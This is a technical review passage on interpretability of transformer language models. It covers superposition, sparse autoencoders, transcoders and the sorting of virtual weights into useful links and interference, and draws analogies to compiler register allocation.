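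Timing and context also help show whether a component frees space or corrects predictions. A component that frees space should act after the last useful read, whether or not the information was right, while one that corrects predictions should respond to what the model is about to predict. McDougall and colleagues found an attention head of the second kind in GPT-2 small, which lowers the score of whatever token the model currently favours. The counterweights described by Ahmad and colleagues also fit the second kind better, since they write words for "true" and "false" and oppose the neurons that carry the model's verdict.

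Head 0.2 in GELU-4L is the best candidate for memory management. Its output hardly seems to depend on the text in the cases tested, and a later layer removes nearly all of it. But Janiak and colleagues did not check whether anything reuses the cleared directions, and the output may be a constant that the model needs for two layers and then has to remove, like a massive activation. Patrawala and colleagues point out that cancellation by the next layer is a poor fit for memory management, because it leaves only one layer in which to use the information. A third possibility is that neurons shrink most of what they read when their gates are closed, without serving either purpose.

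### How long a feature lasts

If components rarely cancelled each other's writes, a feature should appear at some layer and remain visible until the last. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, expected to see this. They trained a single sparse autoencoder on the stream vectors from every layer of a model, so that a feature would keep the same label across layers. They mainly studied Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

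Over 10 million tokens, many features were active at several layers. For any one token, however, a feature was often active at just one layer, and that layer changed from token to token. The variance in a feature's active layer was about a hundred times larger across many tokens than within a single token. Features stayed active over more layers in larger models, where the residual stream also changes less from one layer to the next.

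A feature that disappears from the autoencoder's output may still be in the residual stream. In the main experiments, the autoencoder rescaled every vector to the same variance, then kept only the 32 strongest features for each. The stream's vectors grow longer from layer to layer, so a write that stays the same size becomes relatively weaker and can drop out of the top 32 without any component cancelling it.

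Other studies train a separate autoencoder for each layer and match features by the cosine similarity of their directions. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) compares each feature with those in the previous layer's stream and in the outputs of the attention and MLP layers in between. A match only with the earlier stream suggests that the feature passed through, while an additional match with an attention or MLP output suggests that the layer processed it. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) questions such matching and instead estimates how much an MLP layer changes each feature. It also looks for cases in which an existing feature and an MLP update together produce a new one, which comparing directions two at a time can miss.

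The shortest feature lifetimes come from a model of gene activity in single cells, not a language model. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), 98.2% of the features found in the first layer lasted three layers or fewer, and none lasted beyond layer 11 of 18. Only 2–3% of features in any layer matched one in the next. This study also matched features by direction, so some features that seem to disappear may have changed direction instead.

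A program can move information by copying a value from eax to ebx and then reusing eax. The value's live range in eax ends at its last use there, but the information continues under a new definition. An analyst who watched only eax would conclude that the information was gone. Def-use chains record the copy, but when a feature disappears from one layer's dictionary in a transformer, an analyst can't tell from that alone whether a component cancelled it, moved it to another direction or left it unchanged while the stream's norm grew.

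Even perfect measurements of persistence would not give live ranges, because a register may hold a value long after the last instruction that needs it, and a vector can likewise stay in the stream after the last component that uses it. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) comes closer to measuring use by skipping one layer at a time and recording how the later layers' computations change. Layers in the first half of a model affected later layers much more than layers in the second half did. Late writes therefore seem to serve mainly the output matrix, which reads the stream once, after the last layer, so they have to survive until then even if no other component uses them.

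An analyst could estimate the live range of a single write by subtracting it from the input of every layer after layer k, and from the output matrix's input, and finding the earliest k for which the prediction hardly changes. The estimate would depend on the threshold for a negligible change, because almost every later component reads at least a little of every earlier write.

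## Superposition: more features than dimensions

Later components read a little of almost every earlier write partly because the residual stream has too few dimensions to keep the writes apart. In a stream of d dimensions, at most d directions can be perpendicular to one another. GPT-2 small has d = 768, but each of its 12 MLP layers has 3,072 neurons, and each neuron writes along its own direction. That makes 36,864 directions, or 48 for every dimension, and the attention heads can write along another 9,216.

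Several neurons may write the same feature, so these counts don't prove that the model stores more than 768 features. It could store more if their directions only had to be nearly perpendicular, because the number of such directions grows exponentially with d. Superposition causes interference, meaning that a component that reads along one feature's direction also receives part of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

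### Superposition in a toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of feature strengths, x, into fewer dimensions and then restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction in the compressed space. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is the bias, a constant added to each feature's read-out. In the training data, each feature was zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The networks learned to minimise the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on features that the researchers marked as important.

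Without the ReLU, a network with m dimensions kept only the m most important features, because interference from an extra feature would have added more error than representing that feature removed. With the ReLU, the result depended on sparsity. When features were usually active, a network with five features and two dimensions again kept only two. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

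Two features can share one dimension if they point in opposite directions. With directions +1 and −1, the stored number is h = x₁ − x₂, and the network reads the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). When x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, it correctly reads 0.8 and 0. If x₂ is 0.3 instead, it reads 0.5 and 0, and if both features have the same strength, they cancel and it reads 0 for both. But if each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on only one input in 10,000. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) compare this with a purely linear read-out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. As the two features become sparser, the ReLU recovers nearly all of their variance, while the best linear read-out recovers only half.

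In the pentagon, a feature at strength 1 adds 0.31 to the read-outs of its two neighbours and −0.81 to those of the other two features. The ReLU removes the negative interference. A bias of −0.31 would also remove the positive interference, but it would lower the active feature's own read-out from 1 to 0.69. The trained networks instead had a slight negative bias, with somewhat longer feature vectors to make up for the lower read-out.

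Larger networks, with 400 features in 30 dimensions, built similar shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the feature's vector and Ŵᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1. The fractions clustered at a few values, such as 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an opposite pair and 2/5 for a pentagon. Different shapes occupied perpendicular subspaces, so features interfered only with others in the same shape. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this geometry is at least partly specific to the toy model.

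### How noisy a read is

For a rough estimate of interference in a real residual stream, suppose that the feature directions v₁, v₂, … are random unit vectors in d dimensions. Feature i and k others are active at strength 1. A component that reads along vᵢ then receives

vᵢ·x = 1 + Σⱼ vᵢ·vⱼ

where the sum runs over the k other features. Each term averages zero, because vⱼ is as likely to point away from vᵢ as towards it. The squares of a unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and no direction is special, so each term has a variance of 1/d. The terms are independent, so the variances add up to k/d, and the standard deviation of the noise is √(k/d). With 50 other active features in 768 dimensions, that is 0.26.

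A neuron can remove some of this noise if its activation function and bias together act as a threshold. The table shows how often an absent feature would read above 0.5, halfway between absent and fully present, if the noise is normally distributed.

| Dimensions | Active features | Noise (standard deviation) | Absent features that read above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 5 | 0.08 | fewer than one in a billion |
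| 768 | 50 | 0.26 | 2.5% |
| 768 | 200 | 0.51 | 16% |
| 8,192 | 50 | 0.08 | fewer than one in a billion |
| 8,192 | 200 | 0.16 | 0.07% |

Storing more features produces more false readings, even though the noise in each reading stays the same. If a 768-dimensional stream stores 10,000 features and 50 are active, about 250 absent features read above 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.8 reduces these to about nine, but roughly a fifth of the active features then read below the threshold.

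Interference is worse when features have unequal strengths. A single feature at strength 10 adds noise of 10/√768 ≈ 0.36 to other reads, which is more than fifty features at strength 1 add together. A head's value weights have no threshold, so the head moves the interference to other tokens along with the signal.

The directions are fixed after training, so the same combination of features always produces the same noise. The overlap between al and eax causes no such noise because those registers share whole bits, which an analyst can separate.

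Training could in principle find directions that overlap less than random ones, but it can't reduce the average overlap much. For n unit vectors in d dimensions, the mean squared overlap is at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). When n is much larger than d, this bound is almost 1/d, which random directions achieve on average. Training can still affect which features overlap.

An analyst may find features in the residual stream that no single transformer component can read reliably. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features to recover every possible combination of them. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation of the whole vector need a width only proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor. An analyst can run such a search, but a component has only one linear read followed by a non-linear function.

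### Sharing registers and sharing directions

Compilers also run short of space, since a program may have hundreds of variables and a 32-bit x86 processor has only eight general-purpose registers. Gregory Chaitin and colleagues at IBM published the classic solution in 1981. Their method builds a graph with a node for each value and an edge between any two values that are live at the same time. It then assigns registers so that no two linked nodes share one, much like colouring a map. If there are not enough registers, the compiler keeps some values in memory, which slows the program without changing its results.

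In the five-line program from earlier, line 3 reads both eax and ebx, so their values need separate registers. After that ebx is free, and line 5 could put its result there instead of in ecx. A compiler can record such conflicts as edges in an interference graph, and it must avoid giving conflicting values the same register. In superposition, "interference" refers to noise between features, which the model can tolerate.

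The toy networks similarly tended to assign perpendicular directions to features that always occurred together and opposite directions to features that never occurred together. In one ten-dimensional network, Elhage and colleagues used two sets of ten features, with all the features in a set always active together. Each set formed its own nearly perpendicular axes, so the overlap was between the sets.

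Chaitin's method would reuse ten registers for the two sets only if the sets could never be active at the same time, because an optimising compiler has to be right on every path through the program, including those that rarely run. In the toy data the sets were sometimes active together by chance, so the method would have needed twenty registers. The network shared the space anyway, because collisions were rare and training minimises the average error.

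Compilers also store different values in the same place at different times, but a transformer rarely clears a direction for reuse, so features that share a direction mostly have to occur at different tokens.

Some features can't occur together. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "of". Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, argue that this mutual exclusiveness may be a more fundamental condition for superposition than sparsity. They trained a 12-dimensional toy network of the same kind on 40 features, split into two groups of 20, with at most one feature per group active at a time. Features in the same group overlapped, while those in different groups were perpendicular, so each group had its own subspace. Such a group behaves like a variable that can take one of 20 values and comes closest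 to satisfying Chaitin's condition.

### A crowded list

The inhibition heads in GPT-2 small are a more concrete example of crowding. Merullo and colleagues found that a single slice of one of these heads can control which of two names a name mover avoids. They then tested whether the same signals work for longer lists. Each prompt in their "laundry list" task names N objects, then repeats all but one of them in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. They used 250 prompts for each N from 3 to 20. GPT-2 small became less accurate as the lists grew and was biased towards the last object.

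With three or more objects, scaling one slice could direct the name mover only to the first or last object. Merullo and colleagues therefore combined three slices from two inhibition heads and tried a grid of points in the three-dimensional space that the slices write to. At each point, they recorded which object the name mover attended to most. The space divided into wedges, one for each position in the list. At around nine or ten objects, the wedges became small and began to break up.

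They then set the three slices to a point in the region for the correct object. This raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%, and improvements of over 20 percentage points were common. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. The edit helped less on longer lists.

Merullo and colleagues conclude that the model fails on long lists partly because the space fills up. Because they chose each point using the position of the right answer, the improvement from their edit shows that these three dimensions can direct the name mover, but not that crowding stops the unmodified model from finding the right point. Better evidence for crowding is that the regions break up at about the list length where the edit loses its effect.

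Noise may add to the difficulty. The inhibition heads attend to all N − 1 repeated objects, so several position signals may be present at once, and sharing dimensions works worst when many values are in use together.

### Overlap in trained language models

Measuring interference in a large model is difficult because nobody has a complete list of its features. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, instead measured the overlap between the vectors in the output matrix, which has one for each token in the vocabulary. They did this for four model families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The models had far more tokens than dimensions, and every token had a vector of substantial length, so the vectors must overlap. Their mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the model's width, although the data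 were noisy.

This is the same scaling as for random directions, so it doesn't show that training arranged the vectors carefully. The result also concerns output tokens, and features inside the model could be arranged differently. Liu and colleagues also suggest that interference helps explain why larger models predict text better. In their toy model with strong superposition, the error fell as 1/d for a wide range of feature frequencies. In the language models, the part of the loss that depends on width fell as about 1/d^0.91. Other explanations could produce a similar exponent, and the study did not separately measure the loss from the layers' own computation.

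The toy model also stored common features better than rare ones. The frequent features overlapped about as little as geometry allows, while the rarest overlapped much more. A compiler similarly keeps frequently used values in registers and moves others to memory, but the values it moves stay exact.

Overlap between features' directions can help when the features are correlated. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained toy networks to store which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. Words are correlated, unlike the features in most earlier toy data. For example, "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, and when their directions overlap, "December" contributes to the read-out of "Christmas". In the ideal case, a word's own direction might supply 40% of the correct value and related words the other 60%.

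This arrangement needs smaller weights because no word has to supply its full value alone. It appeared mainly when the networks had very few dimensions or when training penalised large weights, as language-model training usually does. Related words then formed clusters, which the usual account of features pushing each other apart does not explain. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) used features paired with human ratings and also found meaningful overlap between related features in language models.

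Overlap between features can help on one input and interfere on another, which complicates the search for definitions. If part of the read-out for "Christmas" comes from "December", an analyst who discards that part as noise will misdescribe how the model gets the value. But when a passage mentions December and not Christmas, the same contribution is an error.

### Sparse autoencoders

To divide activations into something like the variables that Olah describes, researchers most often use sparse autoencoders, which approximate each stream vector x as a sum of a few learned directions:

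x ≈ b + Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ

The directions dⱼ form the dictionary, which typically contains 16 to 64 times as many entries as the stream has dimensions. A small network computes the strengths zⱼ from x, and most of them are zero. Training minimises the difference between x and the sum, and either penalises large strengths or limits how many can be nonzero. Researchers hope that the simplest sparse description will use the model's own features.

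Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial data with known features. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at once. By the formula above, simple reads of this data have noise of at least 0.45, so the test is demanding.

Of four current types of autoencoder trained, one, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions when all features were equally common, so recovery is possible even with this much overlap. The other three recovered almost none but explained about 67% of the variance in the data. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three 7–9%, mainly the most common features. All four explained about 71% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found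 the right features.

Real models come without an answer key, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that they had partly fixed at random values. One version kept its dictionary directions random throughout training, one kept the weights that detect features random, and one let each direction move only a limited distance from its random start. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, the baselines came close to fully trained autoencoders on standard tests:

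| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The partly random versions have more freedom than their name suggests. In the version with limited movement, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its start. It could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any one direction perpendicular to the start, which is enough to pick up a good deal of real structure. The comparison is a stronger argument against the tests than against the autoencoders, because a test that hardly separates the autoencoders from the partly random versions can't validate either.

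Other researchers have found that autoencoders can split one feature into several, merge features that occur together, or learn different dictionaries from different starting values. Shi and colleagues caution more generally that a direction may match a description in words very well without the model using it, so an analyst also has to change the feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

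### Variables with several dimensions

A sparse autoencoder can also fail when a feature needs more than one direction. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the months of the year in a circle, with December next to January. A circle needs two dimensions. Along a single direction, December and January would be at opposite ends. An autoencoder can still give each month its own direction, but nothing in its dictionary shows that the twelve entries are values of one variable.

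Prieto and colleagues show that word statistics alone can arrange the months in a circle. Neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages, and the months already form a circle when plotted along the two main directions of variation in their co-occurrence. Their network reproduced this circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the matching months. A circle therefore shows that the months share a subspace, but it doesn't prove that the model does arithmetic with them.

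Treating values as separate features also makes experiments awkward. Huang and Hahn describe a model with one feature for "the previous token is John" and another for "the previous token is Mary". When the previous token is John, switching on the Mary feature makes the activation encode both names, while switching off the John feature leaves it encoding neither. To change the value, a researcher has to know that the two features belong together and switch one off and the other on, much as a program overwrites a variable's old value with a new one.

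Huang and Hahn therefore look for whole variables. Their method, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), rotates the stream and divides the rotated coordinates into blocks, each spanning a subspace. It adjusts the rotation so that, within each block, every activation lies as close as possible to its nearest neighbour from another token.

Suppose one variable takes three values along three directions in a horizontal plane, and a second takes two values along the vertical axis. If the blocks are the plane and the axis, each block contains points on only a few lines, so near neighbours are easy to find. If a block instead combines one horizontal axis with the vertical one, it mixes both variables, and its points spread over the whole plane those axes span. NDM sets the block sizes by starting with small blocks and merging any two that still carry much information about each other.

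After layer 4 of GPT-2 small (counting from zero), NDM divided the 768 dimensions into 11 subspaces of 32 to 128 dimensions each. One encoded mostly the previous token, one the position in the text, one the general topic, and one whether a token had occurred before. Several encoded slightly different versions of the recent context, and Huang and Hahn could not explain two of them.

They tested the method on five pieces of information that earlier work had located in GPT-2 small, such as the previous token or the position of the repeated name in the indirect object task. They replaced the value of one subspace at a time with its value from a different prompt and measured the effect on the output. If the information belongs to one variable, nearly all the effect should come from one subspace. For the previous token, the largest effect from a single subspace was 3.60, and the next largest was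 0.03.

Huang and Hahn summarise the results with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and near 1 if one subspace has nearly all the effect. They regard values above 0.6 as satisfactory. NDM averaged 0.71, against 0.56 for subspaces built by clustering autoencoder features and 0.21 for random ones. In two of the five tests, however, the autoencoder clusters concentrated the raw effect better than NDM did. Huang and Hahn also used these same tests to choose the best settings for both methods, so the scores may be optimistic. Training NDM on different text lowered the results on four of the tests.

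Experiments on two larger models gave some support. Huang and Hahn gave Qwen2.5-1.5B prompts that falsely stated that a physicist had won the literature prize, then asked which prize the physicist had won. The unmodified model repeated the false statement about 60% of the time. When they replaced one 256-dimensional subspace with its value for an invented person, the model always repeated it, as if its knowledge of the real prize had been removed. A different subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected only the use of the statement in the prompt. Huang and Hahn caution that they can't tell exactly what either subspace encodes, because the mechanisms in this model are unknown.

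NDM can't isolate a variable with only a few values, such as whether a text is positive or negative, because its blocks start at about 32 dimensions. Some blocks also change their meaning. For example, the block that encodes repetition encodes the current token when nothing unusual has been repeated. The model may really be reusing the space, or NDM may have mixed two variables.

NDM's most important restriction is that the subspaces must be perpendicular, so features can overlap within a variable, where they are mutually exclusive, but not between variables. With blocks of at least 32 dimensions, GPT-2 small could have no more than 24 variables at each layer. If two variables are rarely in use at the same time, a network could store them in overlapping subspaces, as the toy networks did with single features. No division into perpendicular blocks would separate those variables.

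## Large virtual weights that do no useful work

Suppose that an analyst has found all of a model's features. For each one, the analyst knows the direction d along which it writes to the stream and the direction e along which it reads. As between two neurons, the virtual weight between an earlier feature i and a later feature j is then a dot product:

Vᵢⱼ = dᵢ · eⱼ

When feature i is active at strength aᵢ, it adds aᵢVᵢⱼ to the input of feature j, which resembles a def-use link between two named variables. Some of the largest links do nothing useful, even if every feature is correct, so sorting links by size is not a reliable way to choose which ones to study.

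### Fitting a table through 256 dimensions

In a model with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, the direct weights from tokens to next-token scores form a table of 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million entries. If the stream has 256 dimensions, the model stores this table as the product of two matrices with about a million numbers each. The table's rank is therefore at most 256, so every row is a weighted sum of the same 256 rows. Training can't set the entries independently, and getting some of them right forces others away from zero.

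Suppose there are only three tokens, and each should raise the score of a different next token without affecting the other two scores. The table's rows should then be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). No row is a weighted sum of the other two, so the table needs three dimensions. In two dimensions, the best arrangement that keeps the intended weights at 1 spaces the directions 120 degrees apart. The rows become (1, −0.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 1, −0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5, 1), so each token also lowers the other two scores.

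The limit on how little directions can overlap also applies to the full table. If each of the 4,096 tokens has one intended weight of 1, each to a different next token, a rank of 256 forces the unwanted weights to have a root mean square of at least 0.06. Each token has 4,095 unwanted weights, and if they follow a normal distribution, the largest will be about 0.22. A language model needs useful links of many strengths, so size alone won't separate the weaker ones from the unwanted weights.

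Olah named this problem weight superposition in *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a collection of informal notes from Anthropic. It arises when the features at both ends of a link share dimensions with other features. If feature i overlaps with k, and j overlaps with l, an intended link from i to j also creates a link from k to l. The strength of the second link is the intended weight times the two overlaps. With overlaps of 0.5 and 0.4, an intended weight of 5 creates an unintended weight of 1. Olah noted that this can also help a model, since k may be a feature that should promote l anyway.

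### Transcoders

Tokens and next-token scores have obvious meanings, but the MLP layers between them have to be described in other units. Sparse autoencoders can find features before and after an MLP layer. The path between these features still runs through many neurons, and its strength changes with the input.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoid this by replacing the whole layer with a transcoder, a wider layer in which few units are active at once:

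z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input. Training a transcoder minimises the squared error of its prediction plus a penalty on the total activation z. Each feature's reading direction e is a row of W_enc, and its writing direction d is a column of W_dec. From these directions, an analyst can calculate the virtual weights between features in different layers without running the model.

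Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much one can learn this way by trying to explain features without seeing the text that activates them. One feature in GPT-2 small had links from earlier features for semicolons, years, opening brackets and surnames. They guessed that it responds to semicolons inside citations that list several papers, and the hidden examples confirmed it. They had identified the surname features by multiplying reading directions by the token embeddings, which gave top tokens such as "kowski" and "chenko". They also used activations and attention patterns from particular prompts, so this was not a test of weights alone.

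Researchers rated 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from a sparse autoencoder without knowing which was which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's. The transcoder is still an approximation, and some of its features may be less new than they look. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many are really the original model's neurons. In one case study, combinations of four neurons could reconstruct the writing directions of two features for the word "red".

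### Real and unwanted weights in toy models

In a language model, nobody knows in advance which links should exist. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) therefore returned to the small networks that compress and restore a list of features. One can view such a network as a circuit that copies each feature to itself. Its virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW, and ideally only the diagonal entries would be nonzero.

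Under one definition, interference is the observed weight minus the ideal weight. Under another, a weight is interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss. If the ideal weight is 1 and the observed weight is 0.8, the interference is −0.2 by the first definition. By the second, none of the weight is interference, because removing it raises the loss. Here, "interference weight" follows the second definition.

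Two copies of a network with 100 features in 20 dimensions started from different random values. The real weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the unwanted weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. A harder network had to compute random connections among 128 features through 16 dimensions. Its real and unwanted weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. Olah and colleagues had earlier seen a similar overlap in a language model, for a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing data as text.

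Removing each weight in turn takes too much computation in a large model, so the researchers compared signs that a weight is real that take less computation, such as its size, its average effect and how often it has any effect. These signs were much better at preserving the total benefit of the real weights than at finding every real weight. Finding every one matters less because many contribute very little. The researchers describe the work as very preliminary and ask readers to treat all of its claims with low confidence.

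### Features that never occur together

A link can't affect the model's behaviour on ordinary text if the features at its two ends are never active together. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, looked for such links in an 18-layer research model. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer but can write to the output of every MLP layer from there on. The virtual weight between two features adds up all the writing directions that come before the reader:

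Vₛₜ = (Σ dₛ,ₗ) · eₜ

Ameisen and colleagues took 1,000 features involved in addition problems and examined all their links on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. Turner, Wu and Batson, whose 2026 study appears below, report the same kind of finding for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues call their result suggestive, since a larger sample might have included tokens on which such a link matters. Strong negative weights are also ambiguous, because such a weight may be what prevents the two features from occurring together.

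They tried two corrections that multiply the virtual weight by a measure of how the features occur together. The expected residual attribution (ERA) is the source's average contribution over all tokens, counting it as zero wherever the target is inactive:

ERA = E[aₛ · 1(aₜ > 0)] × Vₛₜ

The target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active, because weak activations often have unrelated causes:

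TWERA = (E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]) × Vₛₜ

Suppose a target is active on 1% of tokens, at strength 9 on half of them and strength 1 on the other half.

| Source | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never active with the target | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| At strength 4 when the target is strong | 0.3 | 0.006 | 1.08 |
| At strength 4 when the target is weak | 0.3 | 0.006 | 0.12 |
| At strength 50 whenever the target is active | 0.02 | 0.010 | 1.00 |

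The largest weight has no effect, and both corrections remove it. But TWERA ranks the last source near the top, even though its virtual weight is tiny. Ameisen and colleagues saw this in the real model, where many extremely small weights received high TWERA values. TWERA can therefore rank weak links highly as well as remove unwanted ones, and its ranking depends on the text used to compute it. Neither formula handles inhibition well, because a source that always silences its target scores zero.

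One feature prepares the model to name a game. Sorting its links by TWERA removed many unrelated concepts and kept the most sensible links, including one from a feature for ultimate frisbee. Restricting the analysis to a narrow task also helped. Among features active on at least 10 of 10,000 two-digit additions, most links made sense given the numbers the features responded to.

Cross-layer transcoders can also hide intermediate definitions. For a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into its first layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that this happens systematically because the sparsity penalty favours solutions that skip middle-layer features. An analyst might then see a direct link from an early definition to a late use when the model computes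 something in between.

### Every virtual weight in a small model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied a transformer small enough to write out every virtual weight. It has one layer, with four attention heads and 1,024 MLP neurons, a 256-dimensional stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalisation, so no shared scale changes the links from one input to the next. They replaced the neurons with 4,096 transcoder features and listed the links between tokens, positions in the text, features and next-token scores:

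| Link | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Token or position to next-token score | 21.0 |
| Token or position to feature | 21.0 |
| Feature to next-token score | 16.8 |
| Token or position to next-token score, through a head | 83.9 |
| Token or position to feature, through a head | 83.9 |
| Pair of tokens or positions to a head's attention score | 104.9 |
| Total | 331.4 |

The original model has 2.9 million parameters, so the expanded model is more than a hundred times larger. The two models compute exactly the same output once the transcoder's error is added back.

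Attention scores need a separate kind of weight because they depend on two tokens. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) applies the same idea to features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one prompt at a time. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally", some heads at a later "Aunt" attend to "Sally", partly because features for the names of aunts and uncles match at both tokens. When the researchers removed these features from the keys, the model predicted other common names for aunts.

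Turner and colleagues measure each weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. They estimate this as

½ E[Varₚ(a)]

where a lists the weight's contributions to all the next-token scores and p the model's probabilities for those tokens. The formula uses the variance because adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. For a weight w that affects only the score of token j, it becomes

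½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

where s is the activation of the source. Take a source that is active at strength 1 on 1% of tokens. A weight of 2 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.00000002. A weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.0002, which is 10,000 times greater, although the weight is four times smaller.

A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when one removes it. If the loss falls instead, the weight is harmful. For weights that go directly to a next-token score, the change on a single token is

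log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · 1(j is correct)

ERA and TWERA are rough substitutes for effectiveness, but neither indicates whether a link helps. Turner and colleagues computed effectiveness for every weight over about 537 million tokens. Computing helpfulness for all of them would have taken too much computation, so they mostly used samples.

### "IN" and "utions"

The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". Yet the largest direct weight from "IN" to any next-token score is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The second term in the formula for helpfulness is therefore always zero. The first is negative for any positive weight, so removing this weight would improve the prediction every time "IN" appears.

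The large virtual weight from "IN" to "utions" does little damage because other paths make "utions" very unlikely. It is about a thousandth as effective as the best weights from "IN". Sorting those weights by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible capital letters. A badly chosen feature can't explain the large weight to "utions", because both ends of the link are tokens.

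Large weights are not always misleading. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights raise the scores of the Chinese full stop and of bytes that begin Chinese characters. These weights are helpful, so sorting by effectiveness hardly changes the list. Another feature responds to word endings in French and other European languages, but its largest weights are for Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moves those tokens down the list but still leaves some harmful weights mixed with the helpful ones.

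Large weights can be misleading even without any unwanted links, as a feature for line breaks in code shows. Its largest positive weights come from inputs about position in the text. The feature depends on position less than these weights suggest, because attention also brings it information about position and the two inputs nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount. The most effective weights, which a search for large positive weights would miss, are negative and come from other kinds of whitespace. Attention provides the information that the text is code, and these negative weights stop the feature from responding to spaces as if they were line breaks.

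In a sample of 1,111 weights from all six groups, the least effective had almost no influence on the loss, those of middling effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each group, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. This makes sense, since training does little to correct a weight that hardly changes the output.

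### How many links remain

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them might leave a model that people could read like a program. Turner and colleagues removed the least effective weights first and measured the loss on new text. The loss is in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. A rise of 0.01 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1% less probability on average.

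| Weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) | Weights left |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 | 182 million |
| 70% | 0.011 | 99 million |
| 85% | 0.070 | 50 million |

Removing the smallest weights first gave much worse results at every stage. But even with 85% of the virtual weights removed, there are 17 times as many left as the original model has parameters. Keeping only 1% of them, which is roughly the original model's size, severely damaged the predictions.

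A better measure than effectiveness might not narrow down the weights much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. The 47.6% figure alone is weak evidence that the weights do useful work, because about 44% would be positive if the signs were random. But when Turner and colleagues counted only weights whose helpfulness was clearly above zero, tens of percent of the weights remained, or tens of millions of links in a one-layer model.

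Most of these weights contribute very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.43% of weights account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness. That would be about 8 million weights, nearly three times the original number of parameters. Reaching 99% would take 13.6% of weights, or 45 million. The 2.43% estimate depends on only about 190 sampled weights. It also adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing millions together could have a different effect.

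### What a large weight says about a def-use link

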